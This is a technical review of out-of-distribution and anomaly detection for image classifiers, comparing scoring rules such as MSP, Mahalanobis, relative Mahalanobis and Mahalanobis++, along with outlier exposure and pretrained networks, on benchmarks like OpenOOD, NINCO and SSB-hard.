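Researchers had tested detectors on so many different combinations of datasets that their results were hard to compare. OpenOOD v1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, evaluates about 40 methods under the same conditions. Its largest test uses ImageNet-1k as the known dataset. The near-OOD score is the average AUROC on SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD score is the average on iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. These datasets are grouped into near and far by how well detectors did on them, because the 1,000 known classes are so varied that it is hard to judge by meaning which unknown classes are near.

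With a ResNet-50, MSP scored 76.0% on the near-OOD sets and 85.2% on the far-OOD sets. The best later scoring rule reached 78.2% and 95.7%, so several years of work on scoring rules had added about two points on near-OOD images and more than ten on far-OOD images. Stronger data augmentation raised the near-OOD score to 82.2%, the best in the benchmark.

A ViT trained only on ImageNet-1k was no better than the ResNet. To test pretrained models, Zhang and colleagues compared three classifiers built on base-sized ViTs, scoring images only with MSP and the maximum logit. DINOv2 with linear probing beat the ordinary ImageNet-1k classifier in every near- and far-OOD comparison. CLIP, given only the class names, was much better on far-OOD images but had no clear advantage on near-OOD ones, which is consistent with its weak results on NINCO.

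OpenOOD also has a "full-spectrum" version, which adds blurred, restyled and newly collected photos of the known classes to the ID test set. A good detector should accept these photos, but most methods lost more than ten points on the near-OOD sets, and MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. The drop supports Yang and colleagues' finding that detectors react strongly to changes in image style. DINOv2 still outperformed the ordinary classifier.

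### Subtle anomalies

One-class detectors also lose much of their accuracy when the anomalies resemble the normal class. *Fake It Till You Make It* (Mirzae, Salehi and colleagues, 2022) took each CIFAR-10 class as normal and used the most similar CIFAR-100 class as the anomaly. A detector trained on cats, for example, might have to reject tigers or lions instead of trucks. The table compares this with the standard test against the other nine CIFAR-10 classes. The Transformaly detector trains a second network to imitate a pretrained ViT on normal images, and flags images on which the imitation fails.

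| Detector | Network | AUROC, standard test (%) | AUROC, most similar class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features, nearest neighbours | ResNet-152 | 92.5 | 58.5 |
| Frozen features, nearest neighbours | ViT-B/16 | 91.0 | 65.5 |
| Frozen features, nearest neighbours | R50+ViT-B/16 | 82.2 | 50.0 |
| PANDA | ResNet-152 | 96.2 | 76.8 |
| Mean-shifted contrastive loss | ResNet-152 | 97.2 | 79.5 |
| Transformaly | ViT-B/16 | 98.3 | 82.3 |
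| Fine-tuned on generated anomalies | ViT-B/16 | 99.1 | 90.0 |

Mirzae and colleagues describe the drop as up to 20%, which fits the result for PANDA, but frozen features lost between 25 and 34 points. With frozen features, the hybrid R50+ViT-B/16 was no better than guessing, although the same design reached 96% on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because Mirzae and colleagues identify the most similar class as the one with the lowest AUROC. The test therefore compares a worst case with an average over nine classes.

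Their own detector, in the last row, generates near anomalies to train on. It trains a diffusion model to generate normal images and stops early, when the results are realistic but still slightly wrong. It then fine-tunes a pretrained ViT to tell these fakes from real normal images, and scores new images by their distance to the nearest normal ones. The near score depends on the stopping point. It was 82.7% with very crude fakes and fell to 68.2% with fakes almost identical to real images, presumably because the network was learning to reject normal images.

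They also tested detectors on images of white blood cells, manufactured objects with defects (the MVTec dataset) and different kinds of weather. The next table compares CSI, which trains from scratch, with detectors that start from pretrained networks. All figures are AUROC in percent.

| Dataset | CSI, from scratch | PANDA, ResNet | Mean-shifted loss, ResNet | Mean-shifted loss, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
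| White blood cells | 50.4 | 87.4 | 87.0 | 83.6 |
| Defects (MVTec) | 63.6 | 86.5 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Weather | 91.5 | 81.5 | 92.4 | 85.9 |

Pretraining on everyday photos helped a lot with blood cells and defects, even though neither looks much like those photos. It helped little with weather, where only one of the three pretrained detectors beat CSI, and by less than a point. On all three datasets, replacing the ResNet with a ViT made the mean-shifted method worse, so ViTs' advantage on CIFAR did not carry over.

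Defect detection also depends on how a detector uses the features. PatchCore, which compares small regions of an image instead of the whole, scored 99.6% on MVTec with a pretrained convolutional network, almost 12 points above the best whole-image method. A scratch covers only a small part of an image and barely changes a summary of what the object is. PatchCore scored only 67.2% on one-class CIFAR-10, where the whole object is different.

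### The best scores in 2025 and 2026

Some older tests leave little room for improvement. Barkley and colleagues ran frozen DINOv3 features on nine pairs of datasets, and the large version averaged 99.4% with the simplified Mahalanobis score. It reached 100.0%, after rounding, on five of the nine, and its lowest result was 97.0% on CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) reports results for several kinds of last layer trained on a still larger DINOv3. On the same CIFAR pair, their error rates at the usual 95% threshold were between 1.6% and 3.7%. CIFAR-100 versus SVHN, supposedly a far-OOD task, was harder for every method, with error rates of 18% to 28%.

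Fort showed in 2022 that tiny, deliberate changes to the images erased the ViT's advantage on CIFAR, so a high score there does not mean that a detector is hard to fool. Zhang and colleagues cite 2023 work that found such attacks easily defeat existing OOD detectors more generally.

Of the larger tests, iNaturalist is also close to its limit. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) lists results for seven established scores, and the best reached 99.3% on iNaturalist, 90.2% on NINCO and 80.6% on SSB-hard. Bitterwolf and colleagues had already reached 95.0% on NINCO in 2023 with a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, though they averaged over classes, which can change the figure somewhat. Both results leave room for improvement on NINCO.

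Other recent results on OpenOOD's near-OOD sets are similar. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) combines each of 18 existing scores with a new measure of how far an image deviates from its predicted class along the few feature directions most typical of that class. This improved near-OOD detection with every score on all seven networks tested, but the best combinations reached only about 81.3% to 81.6% on OpenOOD's three standard networks, slightly less than the 82.2% a ResNet-50 reached with data augmentation in 2023.

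These averages include SSB-hard, which may have less room for improvement than it seems. With 41.6% of its images contaminated, an ideal detector would score about 79%, or plausibly anywhere from 77% to 82%, given the audit's sample of 400 images. OpenOOD uses 980 of the 1,000 classes, so its share of contaminated images may differ a little. The 80.6% from 2026 is already in that range, but the detector isn't necessarily close to ideal. An AUROC of 60% on the contaminated images would imply about 95% on the clean ones, while 70% would imply only about 88%. Because both cases fit the published score, a gain of a point or two on SSB-hard is weak evidence that a detector is better at recognising new classes.

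Models that combine images and text still trail the ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k on near-OOD images. CLIP with class names alone scored 81.1% on NINCO in 2023, and the much larger CLIP model in *ClusterMine* reached about 85% in 2025, ten points below the ViT. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tests CLIP on NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, but also on ImageNet-O, a fifth of which is contaminated. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still relies on Places and Textures.

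A newer test, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), goes further in removing differences of style. Its 655 OOD images come from the ImageNet-1k validation set, so they went through the same collection process as the 48,365 ID images. Among networks trained only on ImageNet-1k, the best of 21 scores gave AUROCs of 72.5% to 77.7%. A ViT-B reached 74.6%, compared with 87.3% for the same design on NINCO, and an EfficientNet-B7 reached 77.7%, compared with 88.6%. The new images may simply show harder objects. But one would also expect this gap if part of the success on NINCO came from photos that look different from ImageNet's, the concern that led Yang and colleagues to build ImageNet-OOD.

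## Are purpose-built detectors still useful?

The 2021 record relied on a purpose-built score. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned their ViT in the ordinary way, but replacing MSP with the Mahalanobis score raised its AUROC on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 by almost four points. Scoring rules can therefore still improve detection with a pretrained network, though a rule that helps one network may make detection much worse with another. There is less evidence that outlier exposure, special training methods and generative models help, because most tests of them still use networks without large-scale pretraining.

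### The relative Mahalanobis score

In the same month as the ViT result, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, examined why the Mahalanobis score often fails on near-OOD pairs. They trained a Wide ResNet from scratch on CIFAR-100 and split each image's distance into one part per direction in feature space:

$$\sum_d \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}.$$

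Here $\lambda_d$ is the variance of the features along direction $d$, and $l_d$ is the image's distance from the class average along it. CIFAR-10 images were farther from the class average than CIFAR-100 images only in the 120 directions with the most variance. The two groups looked alike in the remaining directions, which still made up a large part of the total and hid the difference. This is the problem behind the no-free-lunch argument, in which irrelevant attributes add noise to the score.

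The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts a second distance, which ignores the classes and uses the average $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$ of all the training images:

$$S_{\mathrm{rel}}(x)=S_{\mathrm{Maha}}(x)-\big(f(x)-\mu_0\big)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}\big(f(x)-\mu_0\big).$$

Suppose that only one of 100 features differs between classes. The other 99 add about 99 to any image's distance, give or take 14. A known image might get 113 from them and 1 from the informative feature, for a total of 114. An unknown image might get 85 and 25, for a total of 110, so the plain score wrongly ranks the known image as more unusual. The second distance includes the same 113 and 85, because each class has the same average and spread as the whole training set along the 99 shared features. The informative feature might add only 1 to the second distance, because the whole training set is widely spread along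 it. Subtracting the second distance from the first leaves 0 for the known image and 24 for the unknown one.

The table gives AUROC in percent for CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10. Frozen networks have no CIFAR-100 output layer, so MSP does not apply to them.

| Network | MSP | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, from scratch | 80.14 | 74.91 | 81.01 |
| ViT-B/16, frozen | – | 67.19 | 79.91 |
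| CLIP, frozen | – | 71.40 | 81.83 |
| BiT R50x1, fine-tuned | 81.04 | 81.37 | 84.60 |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 92.30 | 94.42 | 93.09 |

The correction added 12.7 points to the frozen ViT but cost the fine-tuned one 1.3 points. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning with labels already removes most of the features that don't help to separate classes. A text classifier for users' requests showed the same pattern. With a frozen BERT, the correction raised the AUROC from 75.5% to 92.0%, while after fine-tuning both scores were close to 98%. (The paper also lists 81.37% and 84.60% for BiT *without* fine-tuning, probably a copying error. Fort and colleagues measured 81.71% for the fine-tuned network with the plain score, so the fine-tuned figures are likely the genuine ones.)

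The bacteria classifier was an exception. During fine-tuning of the pretrained transformer, the plain Mahalanobis score peaked at 77.49% early on, when the network classified only 83.97% of the known test sequences correctly. By the end, it had fallen to 55.87%, while the relative Mahalanobis score reached 72.04% and MSP 72.02%. The 77.49% peak matches the score that Fort and colleagues reported earlier beside an accuracy of 89.84%, so their score and accuracy seem to come from different stages of training. Someone without labelled OOD examples to decide when to stop training can expect a score closer to 72% than to 77%.

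### Which scores suit which networks

When Bitterwolf and colleagues compared scoring rules on NINCO, few consistently beat MSP across networks. On a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the two Mahalanobis scores and ViM clearly did best. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far an image's features lie outside the main directions in which training features vary. The maximum logit also beat MSP on average, but only because it did better on the easier classes. Nearest-neighbour scoring did much worse than MSP.

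The plain Mahalanobis score on this ViT was the best combination in the study, but on other networks the score often did worse than its competitors. Only the relative Mahalanobis score and scores that compare the angles between features improved on MSP fairly reliably. Except for one network pretrained on JFT-300M, each network's best score used its features and not just its logits.

A score that works well on one network can also fail on another. In OpenOOD v1.5, the best rule for a ResNet-50 was ASH, which removes most of the activations in a late layer and adjusts the rest, but Zhang and colleagues noted that it became much worse on transformers. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested a version of ASH on 44 ImageNet classifiers, most of them newer designs. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, it wrongly accepted 90.7% of OOD images on average, compared with 52.7% for MSP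 and 95% for guessing. A team that chose ASH for its ResNet-50 and later upgraded the network could end up with a detector that is barely better than guessing.

### Mahalanobis++

Müller and Hein investigated why the plain Mahalanobis score performs so inconsistently across models. A Swin V2 transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k classified 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, but with this score it accepted 58.2% of NINCO images as known. A ViT with only 84.5% accuracy accepted 31.3%.

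They traced the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. The score models each class as a Gaussian cloud of the same shape, which implies that vectors within a class have similar lengths. In the Swin network, however, lengths varied widely both within and between classes. An image with a short feature vector therefore lies close to the classes whose average vectors are also short, regardless of what the image shows.

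For a two-dimensional illustration, ignore the covariance and suppose that class A has its average at (10, 0) and class B at (0, 2). A class A image at (12, 1) has a squared distance of 5 from its class average. An unknown image at (1.5, 1.5) has a squared distance of only 2.5 from class B, so it looks more normal than the known image. The remedy, which Müller and Hein call Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the averages, the covariance and the distance:

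$$\hat f(x)=\frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}.$$

Only the direction matters now. In the example, the class averages move to (1, 0) and (0, 1), the known image's squared distance falls to about 0.007, and the unknown image's is 0.59.

The table gives the percentage of OOD images wrongly accepted, averaged over OpenOOD's five ImageNet test sets. All the named networks had large-scale pretraining.

| Network | MSP | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
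|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 networks | 52.7 | 42.5 | 41.8 | 34.9 |
| Swin V2-B | 43.4 | 41.6 | 36.9 | 26.7 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 35.0 | 27.8 | 25.8 | 18.8 |
| ViT-B, CLIP then ImageNet-12k | 42.2 | 43.2 | 38.0 | 28.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k | 46.5 | 25.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet-21k | 40.2 | 21.0 | 25.2 | 23.9 |

Normalisation improved the plain score on 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions are the ViTs at the bottom of the table, whose training recipe had produced the best detector in the 2023 NINCO study. Normalisation did not help them because their feature lengths were already regular. On NINCO alone, normalisation lowered the ConvNeXt V2-L's result from 34.6% to 18.4%, below the best 2023 result of 27.5%.

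The change also fixed the failures on synthetic images. A solid black or grey image produces weak activations and therefore a short feature vector, which the plain score tends to accept. The plain score failed 14 of the 17 synthetic tests on a CLIP-based ViT and 10 on the Swin network, while Mahalanobis++ passed all 17 on both.

Better scoring methods seem to matter more with pretrained features. Müller and Hein also tested eight CIFAR-100 classifiers on six OOD sets, including CIFAR-10. For the five networks with ImageNet pretraining, replacing MSP with Mahalanobis++ lowered the average share of accepted OOD images from 51.4% to 27.6%. For the other three, ResNet-type networks apparently trained only on CIFAR-100, it fell from 79.9% to 71.7%. A plausible reason is that pretrained features contain information about unknown objects that MSP doesn't use.

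Researchers are still working on the Mahalanobis score. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on Mahalanobis++ by also using the distances to classes other than the nearest one, because an image from a known class tends to be close to one class and clearly further from the rest. But *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* finds that Mahalanobis detection works very well on some modern vision models and poorly on others that seem similar, and looks for measurable properties of the feature space that explain the difference.

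### Outlier exposure with a few images

Pretrained features can also make outlier exposure much cheaper. The original method used a large collection of outliers to retrain a whole network. Fort and colleagues needed only a handful. They kept the features of the hybrid R50+ViT-B/16 fixed and trained a new linear layer on 110 classes, the hundred known ones and the ten from CIFAR-10. The anomaly score is the total probability of the ten outlier classes:

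$$S_{\mathrm{OE}}(x)=\sum_{c=101}^{110}p(c\mid x).$$

With one image per outlier class, training repeats each outlier 500 times so every class has about the same weight. The table gives AUROC in percent on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10.

| Images per outlier class | Without fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.73 | 98.70 |
| 2 | 92.94 | 99.02 |
| 10 | 95.73 | 99.46 |
| 100 | 97.70 | 99.67 |

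The fine-tuned network had reached 96.23% with the Mahalanobis score and no outliers, so using ten outlier images in total cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 3.8% to 1.3%. Fine-tuning mattered even more than the number of outliers, since the network without fine-tuning scored lower with a thousand outlier images than the fine-tuned one did with ten. Fine-tuning had already gathered the images of each class into a tight cluster, so the linear layer often needed only one example to learn where a cluster was.

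One objection is that these training images come from the same classes as the out-of-distribution test images. A detector trained on a picture labelled "truck" can classify trucks without having to detect that they are unfamiliar. OpenOOD v1.5 therefore requires that training outliers and test images share no classes. The first version of OpenOOD broke this rule, which, as Zhang and colleagues put it, "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem".

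Fort and colleagues intend their method for teams willing to collect a few known outliers for the sake of safety, and for continually retrained systems that can add each new kind of outlier once someone has caught it. The method looks very effective for outliers that recur, such as hikers photographed by a wildlife camera, but the 99% doesn't measure how well it detects the first appearance of a kind nobody expected. The same limit applies to their bacteria test, where using examples from the OOD test classes raised the AUROC from 76.7% to 88.5%.

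Outliers from other classes help less predictably. OpenOOD trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with outliers from 597 ImageNet classes that appear in none of the tests. The model averaged 88.3% AUROC on the near-OOD sets, compared with 80.3% for MSP without outliers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the outliers' resemblance to Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. On the far-OOD sets, outlier exposure reached 81.4%, lower than several methods that used no outliers.

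*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* shows the same dependence on a small scale. A ResNet-18 was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as example outliers. It could reject bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In another of the paper's tests, outlier exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on altered pictures of known classes by over ten points, because the network had learned to give low-confidence predictions for a wide range of images. None of these networks had large-scale pretraining, so a pretrained ViT might still generalise better from one set of outliers to another.

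### Training methods and generative models

Two of OpenOOD's training methods did well on CIFAR-10, but their advantage mostly disappeared on ImageNet-1k. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, MSP scored 88.0% and the best post-hoc method 90.6%. RotPred, which trains the classifier to recognise rotations as well as classes, scored 92.7%. LogitNorm, which fixes the length of the logit vector during training to prevent overconfidence, scored 92.3%. On CIFAR-100, RotPred scored below MSP (76.4% against 80.3%). On ImageNet-1k, RotPred scored 76.5% and LogitNorm 74.6%, against 76.0% for MSP on an ordinary network.

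The gains therefore disappeared even without large-scale pretraining, since the ResNet-50 in these ImageNet tests was trained only on ImageNet-1k. Zhang and colleagues suggest that complicated training objectives need larger networks or longer training. Where no ready-made network was available, they fine-tuned an ordinary one for just 30 epochs, which may have been too few for some methods.

One-class detection provides a more direct test, because several teams in that area have applied special training to networks pretrained on ImageNet. Starting from ImageNet weights made RotNet worse, but PANDA, the mean-shifted contrastive loss and training on generated near-anomalies all did better than frozen features. The successful methods either protect what the network learned in pretraining or give it examples of what to reject. They also work without class labels. When labels exist, ordinary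 fine-tuning already tightens the clusters, so special training probably adds less.

Generative models have gained less from pretraining. OpenOOD leaves them out because, according to Zhang and colleagues, they have not yet been shown to work at ImageNet scale. Modelling features instead of pixels makes the task easier, but a more flexible model of the features isn't necessarily a better detector. Using their Wide ResNet trained from scratch, Ren and colleagues replaced the Gaussians in both Mahalanobis scores with flows. Performance rose from 74.9% to 76.1% for the plain score but fell from 81.0% to 78.3% for the relative one. Barkley and colleagues got their best result on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 with the diffusion-based ReSCOPED on frozen DINOv3 features, but in the reverse direction it did no better than a single Gaussian.

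There is a mathematical reason why a better model of the known data may not help. If $\pi$ is the share of OOD inputs, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input is OOD:

$$\frac{P(\mathrm{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\mathrm{ID}\mid x)}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid \mathrm{OOD})}{p(x\mid \mathrm{ID})}.$$

A generative model of the known data estimates how likely an input is under that data, but the best detector also depends on how likely the input is under the OOD data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* illustrates this with two Gaussian distributions of variance 1, one centred on 0 for the known data and one centred on 2 for the OOD data. A model that fits the known data perfectly flags values far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model centred far to the left of the known data treats larger values as more unusual and reaches 92.1%, the best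 possible. The paper found a similar effect in the features of an ImageNet ResNet-50, where detection steadily improved as the Gaussian model was made to fit the known images less well.

The relative Mahalanobis score can be seen as a partial answer to this problem. Up to constants, it compares the density of the nearest class with the density of all the training images together, so it uses a general background model in place of $p(x\mid\mathrm{OOD})$. This model is only a guess at what unknown images look like, but the comparison cancels the variation that known and unknown images share.

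### Small networks trained from scratch

Many new detectors are still tested on small networks trained from scratch. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a ResNet-18. It builds on the observation that when a classifier ranks "pickup truck" first, it tends to rank the other classes in a typical order. An unknown object may get the same top class but is less likely to produce the same order.

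Their method first works out a typical ranking for each class from an ordinary classifier. It then trains a network to reproduce those rankings as well as the correct labels. If $a_1,a_2,\dots,a_K$ are the logits of the classes, listed in the desired order, training raises the probability

$$P(\text{order})=\prod_{r=1}^{K}\frac{e^{a_r}}{e^{a_r}+e^{a_{r+1}}+\dots+e^{a_K}}.$$

This is the chance of drawing the classes in that order if each draw uses a softmax over the remaining classes. The anomaly score penalises departures from the expected order and from the usual sizes of the logits. Training on CIFAR-100 takes 500 epochs and uses only the top ten and bottom ten ranks.

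RankOOD came second to outlier exposure on near-OOD images in a comparison with 34 other methods. But the room for improvement in this setting seems small. On OpenOOD's near-OOD test for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, MSP scores 80.3%, the maximum logit 81.1%, and many other methods fall between 80% and 81%.

Tests that train small networks from scratch are still worth keeping. When every method uses the same network and data, a difference in results comes from the method, whereas two pretrained networks may differ in many ways. Training from scratch also avoids pretraining overlap, which is a concern on OpenOOD's CIFAR tests because Tiny ImageNet consists of ImageNet classes that most pretrained networks have already learned. Small networks also take little compute to train, and OpenOOD trained its CIFAR networks on a single graphics card. Some fields, such as those that use unusual sensors,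 have no large general dataset to pretrain on.

The last reason is weaker than it sounds, because a field without a labelled ImageNet of its own may still have useful data to pretrain on. Networks pretrained on everyday photos detected abnormal white blood cells far better than CSI did when trained from scratch, and the bacteria researchers pretrained on unlabelled DNA sequences.

A more serious problem is that rankings from small networks do not carry over to pretrained ones. On CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues found the plain Mahalanobis score five points worse than MSP on a Wide ResNet trained from scratch, but two points better on a fine-tuned ViT. A researcher who tested only the first network would have rejected the score that set the 2021 record. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) likewise finds that the plain score performs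 poorly on near-OOD images with a ResNet-18, and that adjusting the covariance improves it. This doesn't establish whether the adjustment would help a fine-tuned ViT, whose features may not have the same fault.

This supports the 2019 advice of Hendrycks and colleagues to include pretrained networks in such tests. Testing on both kinds of network would keep the controlled comparison and show whether the gain holds with pretraining. This is easy for post-hoc scores, which need no training and which anyone can run on public networks, as Müller and Hein did with 44. Testing a training method such as RankOOD takes more work, but even fine-tuning one pretrained ViT with the new objective would be informative.

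### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Yucen Lily Li and six colleagues, argues that no improvement of this kind can solve the underlying problem. MSP and similar scores measure whether the network is unsure which known class to choose, and distance-based scores measure whether the features are unusual. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from a different distribution, so a detector can miss new inputs and flag familiar ones. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an airplane a cat, while a photo of a cat and a dog together can leave it unsure although nothing in the photo is new.

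The second kind of error is common on ImageNet. Logit-based scores barely separated known images that people had given several labels from the unknown objects in ImageNet-OOD, with an AUROC of about 60%. Averaging over several networks does not remove the conflict. This approach treats disagreement between plausible networks as a sign of unfamiliar input, but with enough training data the plausible networks all agree, even though unknown objects still exist.

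The feature directions that best separated ImageNet-1k from ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so there is no single best set to select in advance. Combining MSP with the Mahalanobis score helped only some networks on some datasets.

Parts of the evidence are open to challenge. The paper reports that logit-based scores do no better than chance on the "striped" class of Textures. But Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that this class often shows zebras, which ImageNet-1k includes, so some of those apparent failures are correct recognitions. The paper also calls part of the remaining error irreducible because a linear classifier trained on both known and unknown images could not remove it. This shows a limit only for linear classifiers. The Mahalanobis score isn't linear in the features, and another non-linear detector might separate images that a linear classifier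 cannot.

The central argument applies most strongly to networks that have learned only the known classes. Learning to tell cats from dogs doesn't require a network to learn what distinguishes an airplane, but a network pretrained on 21,000 classes has already learned it. The paper accepts that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, but objects that the improvement is slow and that even the largest DINOv2 model still makes errors. The disagreement is then about how much error a user can tolerate. A score that measures something slightly different from whether an image is out-of-distribution can still be a good proxy for it, just as a fever is a useful sign of infection.

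The paper recommends developing methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This is hard because, by Bayes' rule, the estimate requires some assumption about what unknown inputs look like. Li and colleagues reject a fixed "anything else" class for most uses, such as self-driving cars, because new kinds of input keep appearing. Any replacement will face the same difficulty, and broad pretraining is so far one of the few ways to prepare a network for inputs that nobody has listed.
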